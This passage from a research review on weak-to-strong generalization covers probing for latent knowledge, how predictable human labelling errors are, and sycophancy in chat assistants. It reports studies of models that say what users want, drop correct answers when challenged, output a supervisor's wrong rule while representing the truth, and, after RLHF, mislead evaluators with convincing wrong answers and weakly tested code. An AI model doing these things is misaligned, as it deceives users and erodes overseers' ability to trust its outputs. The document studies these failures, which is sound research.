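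A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert and said that everyone copies her answers. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model that had also been trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated herself several times. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have checked whether two words matched rather than detected an opinion, because the prompt contained Alice's answer followed by one of the two possible answers.

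This explanation doesn't fit the next experiment, in which Alice never gave an answer to the question being tested. The task was to identify the topic of a text. Worked examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the text was about a company. She always got those wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the runs of contrast-consistent search predicted the answer Alice would have given about companies but were accurate on other topics. The two simpler methods mostly gave the correct topic.

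In all of these experiments, a probe trained on correct labels worked well, so the models still represented the truth, but another feature was more salient. The choice of prompt mattered even without a planted feature. Accuracy on questions about common misconceptions rose when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally, although this shouldn't change the information stored in the model.

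One remedy is to remove the distracting feature first. Subtracting the averages for "Yes" and "No" removes the most salient difference between paired statements, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito et al., 2024) points out that the next most salient difference may not be knowledge. Its method sorts the pairs into clusters with similar activations and subtracts the averages within each cluster. This suits features such as "Banana" or "Shed", which divide the data into obvious groups. However, an algorithm that removes prominent features without identifying what they mean could also remove truth, if truth were prominent.

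### A character who is reliably wrong

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 231 + 142 = 373 and accepts 231 + 142 = 473.

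They then trained linear probes on the model's activations in Alice's prompts, using her answers as labels. In these prompts the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could fit the labels by tracking either one. The two can differ in Bob's prompts, so applying the probe there tests which one it learned. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference between Bob's answers and correct ones, even though the model was giving Bob's answers.

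In a harder test, closer to the problem of superhuman supervision, Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example higher than a randomly chosen false one. The table shows the share of the AUROC gap that each method recovered, where 0 roughly corresponds to Bob's answers and 1 to a probe with correct labels.

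| Method | Fitted to Alice's easy questions | Fitted to all prompts without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on labels for paired statements | 0.75 | Not applicable |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Top principal component | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The probe trained with labels gives good evidence that these models represent the truth while saying something else, and that people can decode it on harder questions than those they used for training. The probe recovered about 0.9 of the gap on sentiment but only 0.4 on science questions. The methods without labels did much worse on the full mixture of prompts, even though Mallen and colleagues used correct answers to decide which end of each direction meant "true". So truth was not reliably the most salient feature in these models once Bob's answers were present.

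Mallen and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment with Bob as the supervisor. They trained probes on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, then applied them to Alice's prompts. The model's output there was correct, but the probes didn't follow it. This suggests that the models also represent Bob's answers when answering as Alice, and that probes trained on Bob's labels find that representation. The result is discouraging for weak supervision, because a supervisor with a consistent blind spot is in Bob's position.

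Quirky models are somewhat artificial. Fine-tuning taught them the correct answers for Alice's prompts, which may have made truth easier to decode than in a model trained only on flawed labels. It also taught them Bob's rule directly, which may have made his errors unusually easy to represent. Mallen and colleagues could detect when a model was answering as Bob with an AUROC of 0.95, without any labelled examples of his answers. But the models make Bob's errors in response to his name in the prompt, and a real supervisor's work contains no such cue.

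### Truth directions that carry over between tasks

If a model represents the truth of all statements along the same direction in its activations, people could find that direction with easy questions and use it on hard ones. The simplest way to find it is to subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Marks and Tegmark found that this direction holds up better on unfamiliar data than directions found by other probing methods, and that changing activations along it has more effect on the model's behaviour. The effect on behaviour matters because a probe can detect a feature that the model never uses.

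Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether a probe generalizes between much less similar tasks. They trained it only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to rank sequences of computer commands by whether they were safe or malicious. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the probe's AUROC was 0.87, where guessing would score 0.5. This is striking because arithmetic comparisons and malicious commands have little in common except that one can make true and false statements about both.

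With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the same procedure reached only 0.67. The smaller model did have the information, since contrast-consistent search reached 0.75 with it on a balanced set of commands. The gap may arise because larger models represent truth more uniformly across subjects, which would be good news for the strategy. But two models from one family are not enough to establish that, and a probe can also separate statements for reasons unrelated to truth. Mallen and colleagues found that even random directions fairly often distinguish right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, once someone has decided which end to call "true".

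### Labels chosen for coherence

In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) let a language model label its own training data. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and in which the model can predict each label from the others. Developers can then fine-tune the model on those labels. Because this changes the model itself, it is closer to weak-to-strong training than a probe is.

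The method was competitive with training on human labels at recognising common misconceptions, checking solutions to mathematics problems and predicting which replies are more helpful. Wen and colleagues also used it to train a chat assistant from the base version of Claude Haiku 3.5, the model before any training as an assistant. This assistant outperformed a similar one trained with human supervision.

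This is perhaps the best evidence that concepts people care about are salient to pretrained models. The test on misconceptions even bears on whether models favor truth over popular belief, since the two differ there. But many people have written about why the misconceptions are wrong, so the correct answers are also what well-informed writers believe. A fact that no human knows would have no such support in the training data.

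The search also can't find a concept that isn't salient to the model. Suppose a company wants to approve only code that follows its own unwritten rule for naming variables. Labels based on that rule probably wouldn't be more predictable to a model that has never encountered it than labels based on, say, readability. The search would return some coherent set of labels, but probably not the one the company wanted.

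Coherence doesn't rule out the supervisor's opinion either. If every code change with a race condition is labelled "safe", a model that recognises race conditions can easily predict those labels from one another. A contradiction appears only if the checks also cover related statements, such as "this program can lose a customer's data", and those statements aren't mislabelled for the same reason.

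### Features that compete with truth

Canavan and colleagues argue that most tests of these methods have been too easy, because in the usual datasets no feature is more salient than truth. They built datasets in which another feature is more salient. They used a related method that needs less compute than internal coherence maximization, in which the model labels some examples, its labels are added to the next prompt as worked examples, and the process repeats. Earlier work had found that the two methods produce labels of similar accuracy.

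One set consisted of school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. In one version, Canavan and colleagues added a statement that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Most methods stayed within five points of their original accuracy when punctuation was added instead, and within two points when the tense of the solution was changed. The stated opinion therefore interfered with the methods much more than superficial changes to the text did.

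Another dataset contained public statements with one label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political leaning. Every method mostly tracked political leaning when the prompt was about political leaning, but nearly all of them still tracked it more closely than correctness when the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct. Even the probe trained on number comparisons did this, although all its training labels were about truth. The only exceptions were methods that combined many principal components into one prediction. Canavan and colleagues found a similar pattern with comments on news sites, where most methods detected toxicity even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness.

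A shortage of bad examples is a separate problem. Most real code is safe, so a realistic training set might contain few malicious commands or none. When at least 99% of the commands were safe, no method trained on them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. Only the number-comparison probe on the larger model did better, because it wasn't trained on the unbalanced data. Imbalance wasn't always harmful, though. Canavan and colleagues were surprised that, on the mathematics problems, contrast-consistent search did worse when every training solution was correct, but about as well as usual, or better, when every one was wrong.

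These results are evidence against assuming that truth will be the most salient feature in an arbitrary dataset. They don't show how often another feature is more salient in practice, because the researchers chose the competing features and some of the datasets are unrealistic. The researchers did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, but they note that weak-to-strong methods use confidence losses similar to those in the unsupervised techniques that failed. They also warn that on a task nobody can check, such a failure would go unnoticed until it did serious damage.

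### Labels that favour the supervisor's opinion

A student trained on weak labels has more guidance than any of these unsupervised methods. A feature unrelated to the right answer, such as "Banana" or political leaning, will match balanced labels only about half the time, so a student fitting labels that are 80% accurate will quickly discard it. Many failures of unsupervised search are therefore weak evidence about weak-to-strong training.

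But weak labels can't stop a student from learning the supervisor's opinion instead of the truth, because the opinion fits the labels at least as well. The students in OpenAI's experiments lost almost all their gains when each question stated the supervisor's opinion, and the probes trained on Bob's labels apparently learned Bob's rule. The opinion was unusually easy to find in both cases, so neither shows what happens when a student has to infer it from subtler evidence. Still, these are the most direct tests of whether models favor the truth over the supervisor's opinion, and the models did not favor it in either test.

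Burns has suggested a way to avoid the problem. As Farquhar and colleagues summarise it, a model will contain only a few features that behave like truth, so people could list them all and then identify which one is the model's own knowledge. If the list were short, they would need little further evidence to choose. Ten correct answers, each to a question that splits the remaining candidates in half, would be enough to pick one feature out of 1,024.

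Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list of candidates would be short. Predicting internet text requires keeping track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. The number of candidates may also matter less than finding questions on which they differ. If "safe" and "what the reviewer would call safe" differ only on the 3% of code changes that contain a race condition, a random sample of 100 correctly labelled changes has about a 5% chance of containing none of them. Even when the sample does contain some, someone has to recognise the race conditions to label them correctly.

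One could instead try to identify the model's knowledge by its confidence. On questions that no human can answer, a feature for human opinion should give probabilities close to 50%, while a feature for what a superhuman model knows should often give probabilities close to 0 or 100%. This could work where people know that they don't know the answer. It would fail for the reviewer, who approves race conditions without hesitation, because a feature for her opinion would give probabilities as extreme as those from a feature for the truth.

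Confidence has also been a poor guide to knowledge in practice. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, such as claims about what a government ought to do, which have no agreed answer. A good method would give high or low scores to the mathematical solutions and intermediate scores to the political claims. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. A share of 50% would mean that a method was equally confident about both. Some methods ranked the solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%.

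## How predictable human errors are

Most experiments used small language models as the weak supervisors, but in practice the supervisors would be people. How much of a person's error a student model can copy depends on how much of it would recur if that person, or someone similar, judged the same item again. Statisticians call the recurring part bias and call the rest noise, because it varies between people and occasions.

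### Bias and noise

Suppose many reviewers score the risk of the same code change from 0 to 100. The correct score, t, is 60. The reviewers' average score, μ, is 50, and individual scores X vary around it with a standard deviation of 15. Then

average of (X − t)² = (μ − t)² + average of (X − μ)².

This follows from writing X − t as (μ − t) + (X − μ), squaring it, and taking the average. The cross term disappears because X − μ averages to zero, so the mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance of the noise, or 100 + 225 = 325.

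If the company averages the scores of n independent reviewers, the noise variance falls to 225/n but the bias doesn't change. The mean squared error is 125 with nine reviewers and about 102 with a hundred. It never falls below 100, because scores from the reviewer pool are 10 points too low on average.

Part of the noise can also behave like bias. Suppose 144 of the 225 comes from lasting differences between reviewers, such as how strict they are, and 81 comes from daily changes in mood and attention. Asking one reviewer nine times reduces only the 81. If she labels the whole training set, her personal habits affect the labels as consistently as a mistake that everyone makes, and the student can learn them.

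Averaging over many items can also hide bias. If reviewers score long changes 10 points too high and an equal number of short ones 10 points too low, their average error is zero. But the squared bias is 100 on every change, and a student can predict the bias from the change's length.

Voting on yes-or-no questions has a similar effect. If 10% of reviewers would misjudge a change, a majority vote of three randomly chosen reviewers is wrong 2.8% of the time. If 60% would misjudge it, the vote is wrong 65% of the time, so voting makes a common mistake more consistent.

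| Source of the error | Do more raters remove it? | Can a student copy it? | Does disagreement between raters reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip on one occasion | Yes | No | Yes |
| One person's habit | Yes, if others judge the same items | Yes, if she gave most of the labels or the student can tell which are hers | Yes |
| A mistake that nearly everyone makes | No | Yes | No |

### Image labels from crowds

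These components are convenient to measure on photographs whose contents are known. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories such as "truck" and "deer", with three workers per image. Single labels were wrong about 17.7% of the time, and the majority vote 9.0% of the time.

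The vote helped less than it would have if the errors had been random. If each label had independently had a 17.7% chance of being wrong, with wrong answers spread evenly over the other nine categories, the vote would have been wrong on only about 6% of images. Another sign of shared error is that all three workers chose the same wrong category for about 240 images, when independent, evenly spread errors would have produced about three such images. Those 240 are the 0.48% of images left when the 59.79% that all three labeled correctly are subtracted from the 60.27% on which they agreed.

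Some of the 240 may be images with doubtful official labels. Wei and colleagues found clear cases of this in CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred categories. When a photograph shows a man holding a flatfish, the official label is usually "flatfish", but workers tend to answer "man".

Much of the error depends on the image's true category. In some sets of labels, workers mistook trucks for cars, or cars for trucks, more than a quarter of the time. To test whether the individual image also matters, Wei and colleagues used a trained network to sort each category's images into five groups of similar images. The workers' mistakes differed between groups within the same category by far more than chance could explain. In CIFAR-100, where one worker labelled each image and 40% of the labels were wrong, workers gave pine trees, shrews and streetcars one particular wrong label more often than the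 right one. For many of those images, the most common label would probably still have been wrong if more workers of the same kind had labelled them.

Wei and colleagues then trained image networks on the CIFAR-10 labels. For comparison, they made synthetic labels with the same rates of confusion between categories as people's labels, but with errors that did not depend on the individual image. A network trained on correct labels classified 92.9% of test images correctly.

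| Labels used for training | Accuracy of the labels | Network trained on people's labels | Network trained on synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three workers | 91.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| First worker only | 82.8% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 59.8% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

If we treat the first worker as the weak supervisor, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is about 0.22 with human errors and 0.81 with synthetic ones. The comparison is rough because the labels' accuracy was measured on training images and the networks' on test images. With the majority labels, the student was less accurate than its supervisor. The human labels contained no more errors than the synthetic ones, but the human errors were easier to learn. Wei and colleagues also found that networks became confident in wrong labels more readily when the labels came from people. They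 attribute this to people making mistakes on ambiguous or misleading images.

Better training methods removed most of this damage. One of them, DivideMix, estimates which labels are wrong and trains on those images without relying on their labels. It reached 95.2% accuracy with the first worker's labels, compared with 95.4% with correct ones. So the workers' errors depended on the image but were seldom consistent enough to keep a student that screened for them from learning the correct labels. On CIFAR-100, where wrong labels sometimes outnumbered correct ones, the same method reached 71.1%, compared with 76.9% with correct labels.

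For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image, which is enough to show how opinion divides on a single photograph. They trained networks to predict the spread of answers and tested them on held-out images using cross-entropy, which is lower when the predicted spread is closer to people's. One network scored 0.54 after training on the official labels, 0.42 after training on the average spread for each category and 0.34 after training on the spread for each image. A network can therefore partly predict which mistakes people will make on an image it has not seen.

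Training on these divided opinions also raised the networks' average accuracy on a test set of unfamiliar animals and objects, from 49.4% to 51.4%. People who mistake a cat for a dog reveal that this cat looks like a dog, which is useful information as long as "cat" remains the most common answer. Predictable errors can therefore help a student when only a minority of people make them.

### Recognising the person behind the data

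A student could also learn who supplied a piece of data and adjust to that person's habits. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, using three language datasets with examples by paid writers. A few writers had produced most of the examples. In OpenBookQA, a dataset of science questions, one person wrote 24% of the questions.

Geva and colleagues first added the writer's identity to each example. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, a much larger dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The gain on CommonsenseQA was smaller and could have been due to chance. The model could often identify the writer without being given this information. On CommonsenseQA, it identified the five most productive writers with scores between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect, but on MNLI it scored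 below 0.5.

Geva and colleagues then tested the model on writers who had contributed nothing to its training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 percentage points for all five groups of writers they tried. In a related test with the most productive writers on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, adding a small share of a writer's examples to the training set raised accuracy on the writer's other examples by 10 to 20 points, so harder questions don't explain the drop. MNLI, with 380 writers and about 400,000 examples, showed little of this effect.

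These people wrote both the questions and the answers, so the model could pick up their style. The study also wasn't about mistakes. A code reviewer labels programs that someone else wrote, so they don't contain her style. But if she reviews every change to the payment system and a colleague reviews the rest, the subject of a change reveals who reviewed it, and the student can learn each reviewer's habits separately.

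### Chess moves and blunders

Chess is one of the few activities in which we can check people's decisions against those of a machine far better than any person. Millions of people also play online, on websites that record each position, each move and the players' ratings. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) used these records to train nine networks called Maia. Each learned to predict the move a person would play, good or bad, from 12 million games between players of similar strength.

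The best Maia network predicted 52.9% of human chess moves. Leela and Stockfish, two strong engines built to win, matched at most 46.0% and 41.1%. Each Maia network did best on players near the level it had trained on. Weaker players therefore have characteristic moves that a model can learn, and are not just noisier versions of strong players.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained a network to predict blunders, which they defined as moves that cut a player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. On a test set in which half the moves were blunders, it was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, and 71.7% when it also had details such as the players' ratings, the time left and an engine's evaluation. Another network predicted whether more than a tenth of the players who had faced a common position had blundered, and was right 76.9% of the time. McIlroy-Young and colleagues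 suggest that grouping players reduces noise, as expected from the decomposition. But the comparison isn't exact, because repeated positions come mostly from openings and endings.

An accuracy of about 70% on a balanced test is far too low for a student to copy the mistakes. Suppose players blunder on 5% of moves, and a predictor correctly identifies 70% of blunders and 70% of other moves. It would flag 32% of moves as blunders, but only about 11% of those would be blunders. So even in flagged positions, the typical player usually avoids a blunder, and so would a student that plays the most likely move.

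*Otter* (2026) reports this pattern in a more recent model of human play, which favours sensible moves even when the player makes a major error, because blunders are rare and carry little weight in training. The paper treats this as a limitation, since the model is meant to resemble people. For weak-to-strong generalization it is an advantage, because a model that imitates many people can avoid their individual mistakes. It still reproduces mistakes that most players of a given level make.

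Move prediction has improved steadily but slowly. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which predicts 57.1% of moves on a test where the 2020 networks predict 51.6%. Increasing Maia-3's size from 5 million to 79 million parameters added only 1.7 percentage points. Many positions offer several reasonable moves, so the moves it misses aren't all unpredictable mistakes. For players rated below 1100, *Otter*'s top five predictions included the actual move 86% of the time.

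Some of the remaining variation comes from differences between individual players. Monroe and colleagues describe earlier work that reliably identified players from a few of their games, and other work that improved predictions by fine-tuning a model on one person's play. In their comparison, GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, scored 53.7%, higher than the first two generations of Maia, although it had the advantage of seeing the earlier moves of the game.

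### Choices in psychology experiments

Supervising an AI system will involve a wider range of judgements than chess does. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, the broadest attempt so far to predict human choices. Centaur is a version of the language model Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on data from 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10.7 million choices in tasks such as gambling, memory and learning categories.

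Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants and measured how well Centaur predicted their choices. They used negative log-likelihood, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual choice. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks scored 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where a comparison was possible.

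Binz and colleagues trained Centaur by using low-rank adaptation to add only 0.15% to the number of parameters in Llama 3.1. In OpenAI's experiments, students trained with the same technique still learned their supervisors' errors. Centaur's success makes that less surprising, because a pretrained language model seems to need only a small adjustment to predict people well. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so current models can probably do at least as well.

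Centaur also improved on Llama in experiments unlike those it had trained on. When an experiment replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and Llama 0.63. Both did much worse on questions adapted from a law school admission test, at 1.65 and 1.92. A score of 1.65 means that Centaur typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 19%. The questions may have offered more options than the other tasks, which would explain part of the difference. Still, Centaur made poor predictions about logical reasoning, which resembles checking a research result more than choosing between slot machines does.

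Centaur's critics object that predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. Centaur's input includes all of a participant's earlier choices, and many people tend to repeat themselves. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) therefore had Centaur generate each choice from its own earlier ones. In one task, the better of two options becomes the worse one halfway through. People switch after a few trials, but Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs never. In another task, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur did not. This second result is hard to reconcile with Binz and colleagues' own simulations of the same task, in which Centaur explored about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues also tried a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data. Centaur made far more errors than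 people did and predicted people's choices less well than a specialised model.

This criticism carries less weight for a student that labels separate items, because an error on one code change doesn't affect the next, whereas a wrong choice early in a gambling task affects all the later ones. But the student won't have the supervisor's latest answers when it works alone, so Centaur's scores probably overstate how well the student could reproduce a particular person's answers.

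Other critics dispute whether Centaur models the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching human behaviour implies a shared mechanism. This dispute matters for psychology but hardly matters for weak-to-strong generalization, because a student that approves code with race conditions does the same damage whether or not it reaches that verdict the way the reviewer did.

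A more relevant limitation is that many of these choices have no right answer. Someone who prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 hasn't made a mistake, so predicting her choice correctly isn't predicting an error.

### Length, confidence and agreement

When people compare chatbot answers, anything in the text that sways them, such as length or a confident tone, is also in the student model's input. If raters share a bias toward such a feature, the bias would be easy for the student to learn.

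Suppose raters choose the more accurate answer 90% of the time when it is also the longer one, but only 45% of the time when it is the shorter one. A student that learns their most likely choice picks the longer answer every time, and is wrong whenever the shorter one is more accurate. We can separate the two influences by converting the percentages to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which are 2.2 and −0.2. If accuracy contributes a and length contributes b, then

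a + b = 2.2 and a − b = −0.2,

so a is 1.0 and b is 1.2. Length sways these raters more than accuracy does. If the developer subtracts b, the student favours the more accurate answer in both cases, with a probability of 73%. This assumes that the two influences simply add up, which real raters may not oblige.

The developer can calculate b only because someone has established which answers are more accurate. About a hundred comparisons of each kind would be enough to estimate each percentage to within roughly ten points. Without knowing which answers are more accurate, the developer could tell only that raters tend to choose longer answers, and those may be better because they include details the reader needs. In that case, subtracting b would remove good judgement along with the bias.

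Developers can study some of raters' preferences without knowing the right answer, by changing something that cannot affect it and seeing whether the ratings change. If readers with opposite political views rate the same factual answer differently, at least one group is responding to something other than its accuracy. Much of this effect would cancel out in a panel balanced between the two views, so a preference for answers that match one's politics would add noise to that panel's ratings but bias those of a like-minded panel. If nearly all raters prefer longer answers, choosing a different panel would not remove that preference. Tone is harder to study because a writer's natural confidence may be a real sign that she is right. A developer could rewrite answers to sound more confident and see whether their ratings rise, but the rewriting would destroy that sign.

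### Correcting predictable errors

The patterns that let a student imitate errors can also help people find them. The blunder predictor marks 32% of moves and catches 70% of blunders. If a similar predictor existed for reviewers who are wrong on 5% of code changes, their errors would be too unpredictable for a student to copy, but the predictor could still guide checking. If experts rechecked only the changes it marked, and made no mistakes themselves, the error rate would fall from 5% to 1.5%. Rechecking the same number at random would lower it only to 3.4%.

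A student can copy a consistent blind spot almost perfectly, but one rule is enough to correct it once someone has noticed it. Noticing it is difficult. If every reviewer approves code with race conditions, comparing their labels will never expose the mistake, so an expert who doesn't share the blind spot has to recheck the code.

Corrections also have to describe the errors in enough detail. Wei and colleagues tried a method that estimates how often people mistake each category for each of the others and adjusts the training accordingly. With the first worker's labels, it raised accuracy from 85.0% to 86.9%, recovering about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels. The method assumes that all trucks are equally likely to be mislabeled, but people mislabel some trucks more often than others.

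Careful experts may be harder to correct than hurried crowds. Peterson and colleagues' participants spent less than five seconds on each image on average, and the chess players had only minutes for a whole game. More time and training should reduce careless errors, but won't necessarily remove a mistaken belief. In the risk-score example, bias accounts for 100 of the 325 points of squared error, or 31%. If careful work cut the noise from 225 to 25 without changing the bias, the judgements would be much more accurate, but 80% of the remaining error would be bias, which a student can learn.

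Researchers could measure all these errors because they had an answer key, in the form of official labels for the photographs and a superhuman engine for the chess moves. Without one, they can still measure noise, because half the average squared difference between two reviewers' scores equals the noise variance (225 in the example), whatever the correct score is. They can also measure how well a model predicts the reviewers' scores. But they cannot tell how much of what the model predicts is the reviewers' knowledge and how much is their shared error, because an error that lowers every reviewer's score by 10 points leaves the differences between their scores unchanged.

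The people in these studies may also have learned from their mistakes because their tasks had answers that could be checked. A chess player who falls into a trap loses the game and may learn from it. But someone who misjudges whether an experiment shows that a model is honest may never find out, and the colleagues who trained her may never find out either. Shared mistakes could therefore be more common on tasks that can't be checked than they were in any of these studies.

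## What systems trained on human judgement have learned

Developers have already trained widely used chat assistants on the ratings of people who make predictable mistakes. These systems show what capable students learn from fallible ratings, although nobody set them up to test weak-to-strong generalization. If the assistants have learned what is true and not just what people approve of, they should give the right answer even when raters would prefer a wrong one.

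### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it and criticised it more if the user claimed to dislike it. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants sometimes switched to a wrong one, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

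Ignorance can't explain all of these errors. Sharma and colleagues chose 15 famous poems and checked that each assistant could name the poet. They then asked the assistants to analyse the poems, but attributed each one to someone else. The assistants frequently repeated the user's mistake instead of correcting it.

To see whether ratings encourage this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People also tended to prefer truthful answers, and no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. These labels therefore reward both truth and agreement, and a student trained on them can learn either or a mixture.

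Sharma and colleagues showed crowd workers a user's misconception with two replies, one that persuasively agreed with the user and one that explained the mistake. The workers usually preferred the explanation, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The model that scored answers during Claude 2's training, which was trained partly on human judgements, scored the agreeable reply higher than the explanation for almost half of the hardest misconceptions. When the truthful reply corrected the user without an explanation, the model scored the agreeable one higher 95% of the time.

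Sycophancy has continued in newer systems. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. It also cites a 2025 study in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time.

However, models are sometimes right to give way to a user. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models were more likely to change their answers when a rebuttal contained more reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was correct. But the rebuttals with the fullest reasoning also improved the models' accuracy more than shorter ones did. The most persuasive rebuttal improved accuracy much less. Researchers also measure sycophancy in several ways and, according to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025),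 don't test whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

### Whether ratings are the cause

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on ratings makes a model more sycophantic. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they analyse in an idealised form. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model either agrees, for a reward of r₁, or corrects the user, for a reward of r₀. Then

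odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(β(r₁ − r₀)),

where β measures how strongly training pursues the reward. Sycophancy rises if agreement earns more than correction and falls if it earns less. When different agreeing answers earn different rewards, a few with extremely high rewards can be enough to raise it.

Shapira and colleagues then measured these rewards. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with a false belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

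Averaging across prompts can hide both effects. Suppose a model agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time, and training triples the odds of agreement on 35% of prompts and divides them by three on the rest. The rate rises to 43% on the first group and falls to 8% on the second, but the average is still 20%. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the ratings had done no harm.

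This may partly explain why studies disagree about the effect of ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After pretraining, the developers fine-tuned the models on example answers, then trained them on preferences between pairs of answers. The table averages the results over the three models.

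| Sycophantic behaviour | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the final level of sycophancy was present before preference training. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may matter more than raters' preferences. But human approval could also have influenced the example answers, if people chose answers they liked or if the answers came from assistants already shaped by ratings.

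*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families and reached a different conclusion about pretraining. The pretrained models rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, while every model with further training dropped answers more readily. Pretrained models continue text and often produce incoherent replies, so the result may depend on how researchers prompt them and which replies they discard. The two studies agree that models with some fine-tuning give way to users even before they are trained on preferences.

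Yao and colleagues also found that when the objection named an alternative answer, most of the models with further training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This is discouraging for the argument from salience, because holding the truth firmly did little to stop these models from deferring to the person in the conversation.

### Answers that mislead evaluators

Sycophancy tests put an opinion in the prompt. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training on approval could also make wrong answers more convincing to evaluators who had stated no opinion. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

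Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements. They judged 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. Two of the three training rewards came from models of human preferences. The third, for programming, depended on whether a program passed the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

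| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

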